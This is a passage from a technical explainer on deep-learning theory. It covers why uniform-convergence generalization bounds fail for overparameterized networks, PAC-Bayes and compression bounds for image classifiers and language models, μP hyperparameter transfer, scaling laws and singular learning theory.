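| New point | 0.5 | none | ±0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Training point | 0.5 | +1 | ±0.1 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| Training point with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | ±0.1 | −0.5 ± 0.1 |

A new point's noise is independent of the training noise. Its products with the 100 stored vectors are about ±0.01 each and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about ±0.1. The classifier is wrong only if this total is at least five times its usual size in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million. A training point gets an extra +1 because the weights contain its own noise vector, and that vector's product with itself is 1. Reversing the noise while keeping the signal and the label turns the +1 into −1, which outweighs the signal, so the classifier gets the point wrong. This happens for all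 100 training points.

The training set S and its noise-reversed copy S′ are equally likely to be drawn, because the bell curve is symmetric around zero. S′ is therefore an ordinary sample from the same distribution, even though the classifier trained on S performs disastrously on it.

Uniform convergence lets a theorist set aside a small share of training sets as misleading, say 5%, but the bound must hold for every classifier in the class on every remaining training set. Suppose the theorist makes the class as small as possible by keeping only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining sets. At most 5% of training sets S are set aside, and at most another 5% have a twin S′ that is set aside, so both S and S′ remain for at least 90% of training sets. The classifier trained on such an S belongs to the class and has a true error of almost 0, but its error on S′ is 1. The bound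 must be at least as large as this difference, which is almost 1.

Uniform convergence must set aside the same 5% of samples for every classifier, so it cannot exclude S′ only when judging the classifier trained on S. Giving each classifier its own bound, as the spectral bounds do, does not help, because the value for the classifier trained on S must still hold on nearly all samples, including S′.

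Nagarajan and Kolter use different constants and prove the result for any number of examples, given enough noise dimensions. Their example also suggests why norms grow with data. The noise weights have length √n, which is 10 here, and this cancels the √n in the denominator of a norm bound. Dividing the length of the full weight vector by the margin and by √n gives about 0.8 in this example, even before constant factors, and any bound above 0.5 is vacuous when the two labels are equally common.

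Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem would not apply to a one-sided bound, which would only have to rule out a true error much higher than the training error. This limitation matters because on S′ the classifier looks much worse than it is, whereas someone relying on a classifier worries that its true error is higher than it appears. Nagarajan and Kolter add that existing techniques, even those that look one-sided, control both directions. They examined the two main ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a whole distribution of networks, into a bound for a single network. In their example, one way gives a bound close to 1. For the other, their inequality shows only that the bound is at least about 0.22, which would be poor for a nearly perfect classifier but not vacuous.

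### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter trained a neural network on an artificial task to see whether real networks behave like the linear example. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1. Each point was labelled by the sphere it lay on. The network had two layers and 100,000 hidden units, and the training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. As the number of training points, n, grew, test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

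They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. Because the points cover each sphere evenly, the new set has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new set, even when there were more than 60,000. The argument from the linear example therefore applies here too.

Pictures of the network's decision boundary show the reason. Near a training point, the boundary bulges so far that the network misclassifies the matching point on the other sphere. Near a random new point, it usually runs between the spheres, where it should. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities around the training data. The large-scale shape would explain why networks generalize, and the irregularities would explain why uniform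 convergence cannot show that they do.

This remains a conjecture for deep networks in general. The argument requires a second data set with the right distribution that the network gets almost entirely wrong, and they built one only for artificial data. The spheres also had to be close together. When the outer radius was 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly, so the argument no longer worked. The results also don't show whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularization, though networks generalize without such regularization too.

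### Defences of uniform convergence

The quickest reply came within the year. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the technique fails when applied directly to the learned classifier, and prove a similar failure for linear regression with more coefficients than examples. They propose to apply it to a stand-in instead. For any stand-in, the gap of the learned classifier is the sum of three parts:

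gap = (true error of learned − true error of stand-in) + (gap of stand-in) + (training error of stand-in − training error of learned)

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part. In the example with 10,000 noise dimensions, a natural stand-in is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This leaves a single weight, so a small bound is easy to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this stand-in and objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. The formula shows that a full explanation also needs a proof that the noise weights do little harm on new points. The calculation of ±0.1 above provides that proof, but it relies on knowing how the noise is distributed.

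The defence therefore saves a role for uniform convergence, but not the claim that it can explain generalization by itself. Negrea and colleagues describe their method as separating the part of the explanation that uniform convergence provides from the part it does not. They did this for linear regression and for a classification problem modelled on the one with noise dimensions, but not for a deep network trained on real data. Their stand-in for regression is the solution that training would have found if the labels had contained no noise, which can be used in a proof but not computed in practice. They also had to correct the regression result because its proof lacked an assumption. They had first claimed to need weaker conditions than an existing analysis by Peter Bartlett and others, but the corrected version uses the same conditions and gives essentially the same bound.

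Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead require a bound to hold only for functions that fit the sample perfectly. The twin S′ is then no longer a counterexample, because the classifier trained on S gets S′ wrong, so the bound doesn't have to cover that classifier on S′. With training error fixed at zero, the bound only has to limit how high the true error can be, which makes it one-sided in effect. They used this to show why some linear models with small weights predict well despite fitting noisy data exactly. This is a success for norm-based bounds, but the proof covers linear regression on normally distributed data, and they claim an explanation only "in some settings".

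The ordinary margin bound fails even when it is one-sided. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) covers bounds that shrink as a fixed power of the margin, as the familiar ones do. On a linear problem with many more dimensions than examples, any such bound stays above a fixed constant for about half of all training sets, even for classifiers with almost the largest possible margin. So the later work has found one-sided arguments that succeed in simple models, but none that explains the performance of ordinary deep networks.

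### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

All of these replies assume something about the data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proved that such assumptions are unavoidable. The paper calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. Its first result concerns bounds calculated from the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such bound can be uniformly tight, and any estimate of the true error will be off by at least about one eighth in a large share of cases.

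To illustrate the proof, suppose a network is large enough to label 100,000 photographs "cat" or "no cat" in every possible way. The correct labels are one of these patterns, chosen at random, and the network trains on 50,000 of the photographs. Two algorithms both produce functions that fit the training labels perfectly.

One algorithm favours the correct pattern from the start and outputs it, so its true error is 0. The other picks at random among all the patterns that fit. It gets about half of the unseen photographs wrong, and half of all the photographs are unseen, so its true error is about 25%. Someone who sees only the training set and the learned function can't tell which algorithm produced it, so any single estimate they make must be off by at least 12.5 points for one of the two. A bound that is valid for the second algorithm is therefore too pessimistic for the first.

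A bound that also took account of the algorithm might do better. For example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a good estimate of the true error of an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same function. Gastpar and colleagues proved that the difficulty returns for algorithms that learn something. When there are too few examples to learn every possible rule, an algorithm that does well on some rules has to do badly on others. If the training samples from these two groups of rules look alike often enough, no calculation can reliably determine whether the algorithm has done well or badly.

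They worked this out for rules based on arithmetic remainders and a family of algorithms biased towards some of those rules. With 11 possible labels, an estimate of the true error will be off by about 0.45 at least 40% of the time. The true error in that problem is either 0 or about 0.91, so the estimate is little better than a coin toss. Some networks can learn related rules, but the problem is very different from classifying photographs.

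This result covers far more kinds of bound than the example with noise dimensions, which concerns only uniform convergence, but it is weaker in another respect. Nagarajan and Kolter showed a failure on one specified distribution, whereas the new theorems show only that a bound must fail on some combinations of algorithm and distribution. They do not show that any particular bound is loose for ordinary training on ordinary photographs. In the cat example, the labels are unrelated to the pictures, and nobody expects to learn from such data.

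Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may reject the demand for uniform tightness or deny that the theorems apply to particular published bounds. They think the first theorem does cover the spectral bounds and many others. In their view, theorists can obtain tight bounds for overparameterized networks either by naming the distributions for which a bound is meant to be tight or by making assumptions about the training algorithm that exclude the problematic cases. They argue that many published bounds do neither.

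## Can generalization bounds now say anything useful about large networks?

A theorist can also guess in advance which networks training will find, and accept a loose bound if the guess is poor. Dziugaite and Roy took this approach in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, published the same year that the random-label paper won its award. As far as they knew, theirs were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. Such bounds now exist even for language models with billions of parameters. Most are much looser than the bound a held-out test gives, and many apply only to an altered version of the network, so their value depends largely on whether they help explain why networks generalize.

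### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") covers a distribution over networks instead of a single one. Before the data arrive, the theorist fixes a distribution P. After training, the theorist may choose any distribution Q, but the bound grows with the distance between Q and P. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. In a simple form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

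true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1) )

This looks like the finite-class bound with the divergence in place of ln|H|. The bound depends on how precisely training had to set the parameters, rather than directly on how many there are. If most weights can vary a good deal without spoiling the fit, Q can be broad, which makes the divergence smaller.

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They centred P on the random initial weights. They started with Q as a bell curve around the trained weights, with a separate width for each weight, then adjusted its centre and widths to minimize the bound. The bound therefore applies to a randomized network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction. The table shows the results for a network with about 471,000 parameters.

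| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error of the randomized network | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Its error on new images | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the true error | 16.1% | 135% |

(The 16.1% comes from a sharper version of the formula. The one above gives about 24%.)

The bound passes the random-label test, since it is informative for the true labels and vacuous for the random ones. For six networks trained on true labels, the bounds on error ranged from 16% to 22%, while their error on held-out images was about 3%. A divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, although the weights take up 15 million bits of memory.

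### A network in 8,000 bits

The same idea works for a single network if its weights compress well. The theorist fixes a file format before seeing the data and gives a network whose file has C bits a weight of roughly 2^(−C). In the weighted version of the finite-class bound, 0.693 × C then replaces ln|H|. For a network that compresses to 8,000 bits and 50,000 training examples,

gap ≤ √(5,545 / 100,000) ≈ 0.24

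For a million-parameter network stored at full size, the formula gave 15.

Compression bounds also distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. Random labels have no pattern, so 50,000 of them from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces them all from the images needs a file of at least about that size on average, for which the formula gives a bound of 1.07. No compression method can therefore make the bound informative for a network that has memorized random labels.

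Wilson describes the calculation as straightforward: train the network by any method, measure its training error and file size, and put both into the formula. The hard part is making the file small enough without badly reducing the network's accuracy, because the guarantee applies to the network reconstructed from the file. Researchers therefore often train networks to be compressible. In one method, called subspace training, the weights equal their random starting values plus a fixed random matrix times a short list of trainable numbers. A random seed reproduces the starting values and the matrix, so the file only has to contain the seed and the list. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and others that bounds the error of such a network on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%.

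### From images to language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually followed. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) addressed two problems that image classifiers do not have. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so they counted each document as one example. The loss can also be infinite, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which keeps every probability above zero. A language model has far more parameters than there are documents, so they combined subspace training with LoRA, which limits the change to a weight matrix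 to a product of two thin matrices.

One set of their results limits the loss to 12.09 bits per token and the next-token error rate to 96.17%. This guarantees an accuracy of at least 3.8%, nearly 2,000 times that of random guessing. The bounds also improved with model size. However, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) point out in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the models covered by the guarantee were compressed so severely that they wrote poor text.

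Their remedy was to count every token as an example, using results about martingales, a type of random sequence in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. Training sets contain many more tokens than documents, so much milder compression is enough. This let them obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. But the guarantee is narrower. It applies to the case where every context in the training text stays the same and only the next token is drawn afresh, so it does not directly cover new documents.

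Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound. Compute-optimal models divide a fixed computing budget between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss, which takes about 20 training tokens per parameter. Let c be the size of the stored model per training token, so that c = 0.693 × (bits per parameter) × (parameters per token). Then

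gap ≤ c · ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + rounding loss

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The √(2c) term pays for mixing in uniform guesses, and the last term is the damage from storing each weight in only a few bits. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 3 bits per weight. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, a total of 1.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats and guessing costs about 11. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to a uniform choice among 7 tokens, the guaranteed 3.8 to one among 45, and guessing to one among 50,000.

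The bound applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights and slightly smoothed predictions, which is a much smaller change than a hundredfold compression. The researchers calculated it for Pythia, a family of open language models, with weights rounded to 4 bits. Both the bound and the loss fell as the models got larger, though the researchers left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding its weights failed. A compute-optimal model is also not overparameterized if each token counts as an example, so the original puzzle is less acute for language models than for image classifiers.

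### Guarantees for reasoning models

Many current language models go through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves a bound on the resulting accuracy. It treats the model from before this stage as given, so only the change to the model's weights counts towards the file size. For example, if the update fits in 100 bits and there are 10,000 training problems, the guaranteed accuracy is about six percentage points below the training accuracy.

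Ordinary training produces far larger updates, so they first trained a "teacher" model in the usual way. They then trained a "student" to imitate it while changing only a handful of numbers, and rounded those numbers. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of that of the fine-tuned models and 9% to 51% above that of the original model. These are the most practically relevant of the language-model bounds, but they cover only the student, and a company would probably prefer to deploy the teacher.

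### Bounds for the network people actually use

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, observe that most deep-learning bounds are vacuous, impossible to compute, or valid only for a modified model. They propose to train a simpler surrogate with a good bound of its own, and then count how often it disagrees with the real network on fresh, unlabelled inputs. The real network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

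error of network ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a surrogate from the network itself. The network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, and the surrogate gives a new image the most common label among the training images with the most similar lists. They set aside a fifth of the training images at a time, train a second network on the rest, and measure three rates: how often the surrogate errs on the images set aside, how often it disagrees with the second network, and how often the second network disagrees with the one trained on all the images. The bound is the sum of these rates plus allowances for chance. For ResNet-18, a standard network, the bound on CIFAR-10 is 8.0 percentage points above the test error. For the larger ResNet-50, the bound is 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100,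 where random guessing is wrong 99% of the time.

This is a good result for an unmodified network, but the method relies on images that the second network has not seen. Those images have labels, so simply counting the second network's mistakes on them would give a tighter bound. The surrogate is worthwhile only if it helps explain why the network generalizes.

The same question arises more sharply for Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a language model's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound charges for the choice of a pool of features that the data activate. For GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37.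 (The measured figure is for predictions blurred with uniform guesses, with the sparse features in place of the original signals.)

Almost 7 of the 14.84 bits come from the term for choosing the pool, which is larger than necessary. The pool contains 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, so it can be specified by the 177 features it leaves out. Counting those choices directly reduces the term to about 1.4 bits and the whole bound to about 9.3. But a pool containing more than 99% of the dictionary is hardly evidence that the model generalizes because it uses few features. The bound also has no term for the model's 124 million weights, because it uses 70,000 held-out text sequences and treats the model as fixed. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the model's loss on those sequences would give a tighter bound. That bound would be within about 0.1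 bits of the measured loss. They defend their own bound as an explanation, but it is not a convincing one for this model.

### Wilson's case for old tools

Wilson makes the most general argument that compression bounds do explain deep learning. He recommends keeping complicated functions in the class but preferring simpler ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. The older advice was to exclude complicated functions. One example is a polynomial with terms up to x^150, trained with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the polynomial stays close to a line, because the higher terms increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher terms and fits the noise exactly. Bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity depend on everything the polynomial could fit, while a bound that gives simpler functions more weight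 depends on the function it ends up with.

The polynomial shows benign overfitting, meaning that it can fit noise perfectly yet predicts well when the data have structure. Wilson repeats the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels and finds the same behaviour in a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model. Wilson thinks weighted bounds explain benign overfitting in both models.

Wilson gives a similar account of double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data may fall, rise as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data, then fall again. In linear regression with as many parameters as examples, typically only one setting of the parameters fits the data, including its noise. With more parameters, many settings fit, and the usual method favors those with small norms. Wilson tracks the change with effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions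 in which moving the weights sharply increases the loss. In both a linear model and a ResNet-18, effective dimensionality rose until the model could fit the data, then fell along with the error. Göring and colleagues locate double descent in a network's final linear layer rather than in the features that feed it, which fits well with an explanation drawn from linear models.

On this account, larger networks do better partly because weight settings that are easy to compress make up a growing share of those that fit the training data. If so, the training method should not matter much. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained normally. This is evidence against the idea that gradient descent itself keeps networks from overfitting, though nobody could train a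 large network by random draws.

### Does a true bound explain anything?

A held-out test also gives a true bound, but it doesn't explain why the network succeeds. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that accounts like Wilson's leave an explanatory gap as well. Classical theorems show that small classes of functions generalize, whether or not the functions in them are simple. On the newer accounts, training instead selects simple individual functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity to generalization. They add that simplicity depends on the language of description, because a function with a short file in one format can have a long one in another.

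Wilson's weighted bound looks like such a theorem, since it applies to individual functions and is tighter for those with short files. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that it is tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen format, which is an assumption about the data. For example, a theorist could pick a thousand complicated functions by lottery before seeing any data and divide all the weight among them. If one of them then fit 50,000 examples, the theorem would guarantee a gap of at most about one percentage point. So the guarantee is tight when a bet made in advance succeeds, whether or not the function is simple. Short files are a natural bet, but the proof doesn't explain why that bet succeeds for photographs and text.

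That objection is right about the theorem, but the bounds still have some value as explanations. Experiments found that about 7,400 bits are enough to specify a randomized network that classifies MNIST well, and the theorem shows that this fact implies good performance on new digits. A held-out test doesn't connect compressibility to performance in this way. The bounds don't explain why training on natural data leads to compressible networks at all, and the people who compute them agree. Wilson calls the stronger preference of larger models for compressible solutions an open question. Finzi and colleagues write that their information argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

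Wilson's claim about benign overfitting also has a more specific problem. Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are wrong at random and a network fits them all. The wrong labels alone contain about 39,000 bits of information, so the formula gives a bound of at least 0.52, however well the network does on new images. The bound correctly rises with the amount of noise, but it counts every memorized mistake as harmful, and the puzzle was that memorized mistakes often do little harm. Analyses of linear regression address this more directly by separating the part of the solution that predicts from the part that fits the noise.

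Another way to test an explanation is to remove the supposed cause. Göring and colleagues interfered with training so that images of the same category were no longer close together in the last hidden layer. The networks still fitted all their training data but no longer generalized. This result is better evidence about what makes networks generalize than the size of any bound. The bound was still useful because it gave them a quantity to interfere with.

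### Distribution shift and rare failures

Like the classical bounds, these guarantees do not carry over to a different source of data. Zhu and colleagues leave out environments that change between training and deployment. They extend their result to a different set of problems only if labelled examples from that set are available, and the bound then reduces to an ordinary test on those examples. Göring and colleagues also report bounds under distribution shift, for classifiers built on the features of networks trained elsewhere. The best of these classifiers has a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet and 43.0% on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of similar photographs. They calculated the second figure from labelled ImageNet-V2 images, so it was not a prediction made before the shift.

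The bounds also limit averages, which rare failures barely affect. A language model could give a disastrous answer to one request in a million with almost no effect on its average loss per token. Finzi and colleagues also point out that a bound on predicting natural text may be a poor guide to the quality of the text a model writes. Even a bound that counts failures directly can't get close to such a low rate. For a network that compresses to 8,000 bits and makes no training errors, a sharper form of the bound guarantees an error rate of at most about 5,500 divided by the number of examples, which is 11% for 50,000 examples. To guarantee less than one failure in a million, the network would have to make no mistakes on about 5.5 billion examples.

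## Has any other theory of deep learning predicted something that engineers use?

Yes. The branch of deep-learning theory that studies how networks change during training has produced a method that several companies have used to choose settings for large training runs. Deep learning therefore has some usable theory, but this branch addresses a different question from the one generalization bounds failed to answer, which is why trained networks perform well on new data.

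### Networks of infinite width

A layer's width is the number of units in it. Physicists often treat a gas as if it contained infinitely many molecules, because the equations become simpler and still describe real gases well. Theorists similarly treat wide layers as infinitely wide, but the result depends on how much they scale down the network's output as they add units.

In a network with one hidden layer of N units, the output is the sum of the units' contributions times a scaling factor. While the weights are still random, the contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √N. A factor of 1/√N keeps the output about the same size for any N when training begins. During training, however, the units change in a coordinated way, so their changes add up. If each of 10,000 units shifts its contribution by 0.01, the sum shifts by 100 and the output by 1. The network can therefore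 learn its task even though no single unit changes much.

As the width goes to infinity, these individual changes become negligible, and the output becomes a linear function of the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θ for the current ones, and ∇f(x; θ₀) for how strongly the output for input x responds to each weight. Training is then a form of linear regression. The network's design matters only through the neural tangent kernel,

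K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for x. For networks in this limit, theorists can accurately predict the average error on new data, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

During training, the hidden units of an ordinary network come to respond to useful features of the data, such as edges or fur in photographs. In the kernel limit the features don't change, so the theory often predicts that a network needs more examples than it really does.

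With a factor of 1/N, each unit has to shift its contribution by about 1 to move the output by 1, a hundred times as much as before, so features change during training. Several groups worked out this version around 2018. It is called mean-field theory because it follows the whole population of units instead of each one. The difference also shows up in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. The weights grew and lined up with those of the three units when they scaled the output down, but hardly moved when they made the scaling factor 300 times larger, although the loss still fell.

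For some years this training theory covered only networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu, then at Microsoft, were among those who extended it to deeper networks. They found that every workable way of scaling a network with its width either keeps its features fixed during training or lets them change. They named the version with changing features the maximal-update parameterization, or μP.

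### From a limit to a tuning rule

Engineers must choose many settings before training, including the learning rate, and testing them on a large model is extremely expensive. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 3.7 billion parameters that trained for 100 hours on 128 processors. Testing every combination of eight values for each of two settings would take 64 such runs, or about 820,000 processor hours. Finding the best settings on a small model and copying them to the large one would be much cheaper, but when a network is set up in the standard way, the best learning rate changes with its width.

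*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a network simple enough to work out by hand. The network multiplies a number by each of n input weights, multiplies each result by a matching output weight, and adds up the products. In one training step, each output weight moves in proportion to its matching input weight, and vice versa. The table shows roughly how much updating each set of weights changes the output, where g is the strength of the training signal.

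| Set-up | Change due to output weights | Change due to input weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1 | g × n | g |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | g | g / n |
| μP | g | g |

In the standard set-up, a learning rate that suits a narrow network makes the output of a wide one explode. Lowering the rate for the whole network prevents this, but the input weights then almost stop learning. For a network of width n, μP makes the learning rate proportional to 1/n for the output weights and to n for the input weights, and starts the output weights at a smaller size. Both sets then contribute equally at any width. With Adam, a widely used training method, μP halves the learning rate of the hidden and output weights whenever the width doubles and leaves the input weights' rate unchanged.

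If every layer learns at the same pace regardless of width, the best settings should stop changing once a network is wide enough. Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, using settings they had found on a model 168 times smaller. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The resulting model outperformed the published GPT-3 of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. The comparison is flawed, because they mistakenly used a different attention mechanism when they reran the model with the original settings, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic. Their test on BERT-large, an older language model, is clearer evidence of what μP adds. With μP, settings copied from a small model lowered its test loss from 1.731 to 1.683, but training failed when they copied settings without μP.

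The theory does not specify how wide the small model must be. It has to be wide enough for its best settings to match the large model's, even though the large model is only worth training if it performs much better. Yang and colleagues called it a theoretical puzzle that both can be true at the same width. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) proposes that a few main components of the training process determine the best settings and stabilize early as width grows, while many smaller components keep changing.

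μP also leaves the original puzzle about generalization where it was. It concerns how to reduce training loss, and Yang and colleagues do not expect it to carry over settings such as dropout, because the right amount of regularization depends on the data as well as the model.

### Independent tests and users

Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained language models of three widths, with 5 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In the standard set-up, the widest model's best learning rate was one-sixteenth of the narrowest's. Using the narrowest model's best rate on the widest gave a loss of 7.25 instead of 2.74. With μP, the same rate was best at all three widths, though Lingle tried only rates that differed by factors of four, so smaller shifts would not have shown up. μP also worked in most of the variations Lingle tried, but not with trainable scaling factors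 in the normalization layers or with the usual form of weight decay.

These exceptions matter because many modern language models have both features. *u-μP* (2024) confirms that the best settings change with width when plain μP is combined with the usual way of training Llama, Meta's family of language models. The 2022 experiments had made many passes over a small data set at a constant learning rate, which made the transfer look better than it was. Removing the trainable factors and changing the weight decay made the settings transfer again.

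More recent results are less favourable. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared μP with a formula that they had simply fitted to experiments on smaller models:

learning rate = 38.5 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted rate gave clearly better models at both 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They also found no benefit in tuning the learning rate separately for different parts of the network, which is the central idea of μP. Similarly, *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) reports that an extension of μP made a text generator with 1.7 billion parameters worse. The theory is a good first approximation, then, but a curve fitted to enough experiments can beat it.

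Companies use μP anyway. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports tuning settings on smaller models and using μP to transfer them to the company's main models, the largest of which has 111 billion parameters. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports doing the same for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes using related transfer rules, though not μP itself, for a model with 560 billion parameters. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes the method as widely adopted for language models and extends it to image generators. *σTransfer* (2026) extends it to estimates of uncertainty, so that a small network can choose which examples people should label for a large one. The leading laboratories publish too little to show whether they rely on μP.

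### Scaling laws

Engineers also use scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power spent on training. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the law has the form

L = a × C^b + c

where C is computing power and c is the loss that would remain however much of it the company used. The exponent b is negative. If it were −0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power would remove about 11% of the loss above c. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The prediction, made shortly after the main run began, closely matched GPT-4's final loss.

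OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. The predictions were mostly accurate, although the model did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning task, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI considers forecasts of a model's abilities important for safety, so errors in them matter more than an error in the predicted loss.

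Researchers discovered scaling laws by experiment, much as Kepler found the laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them. Theorists have since proposed several explanations, most of which trace the power law to the structure of the data. According to Simon and colleagues, none can reliably predict the exponent for a realistic model before anyone measures it. Scaling laws show that deep learning is regular enough to predict, but theory has contributed little to them so far.

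### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, addresses generalization more directly. It starts from the fact that many different weight settings can produce the same function. Suppose a tiny model multiplies two inputs by weights b₁ and b₂, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a third weight, a. If a is zero, the output is zero whatever b₁ and b₂ are. Mathematicians call such settings degenerate. But the model outputs the average of its inputs only if a × b₁ and a × b₂ both equal 0.5.

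If all three weights are drawn at random between −1 and 1, both products are within 0.01 of zero about 2% of the time, but within 0.01 of 0.5 only about 0.01% of the time. The simpler function therefore takes up about 200 times as much of the space of possible weights, or about 2,000 times as much if the tolerance is ten times smaller.

The theory summarizes this with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. The share of settings whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a smaller λ means a larger volume. In the example, λ is 1/2 for the zero function and 1 for the average. If the model had no degeneracy, λ would be half the number of parameters, which is 3/2 here. Supporters argue that λ measures a network's complexity better than its parameter count does, and that large networks generalize because simple functions occupy so much of the space.

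The main objection is that the theorems describe Bayesian learning, which considers all weight settings at once and favors those that fit the data, so regions of good settings with more volume automatically count for more. Gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point and need not end in the largest region. The experiments with randomly drawn weights that Wilson cites suggest that volume does matter, at least in small networks.

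Critics raised further problems in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 blog post by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan. One wrote that the theory shows that networks favour some solutions, but not that those solutions are good. Another doubted that formulas derived for large amounts of data apply to overparameterized networks. A defender replied that such approximations often work well with limited data and that experiments must settle the question. The defender conceded that the theory shows only how very large models could generalize, not why they do, but expected further work to narrow the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The theory is a promising account of generalization, but it has not yet produced rules that engineers can use.

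### The case for "learning mechanics"

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen coauthors argued that these strands of research were growing into a single science, which they called learning mechanics. They offered five lines of evidence:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, deep networks without nonlinear units learn the strongest patterns in their data first.
2. Limits such as infinite width reveal behaviour that also occurs in finite networks.
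3. Simple laws, including scaling laws, describe some overall properties of training.
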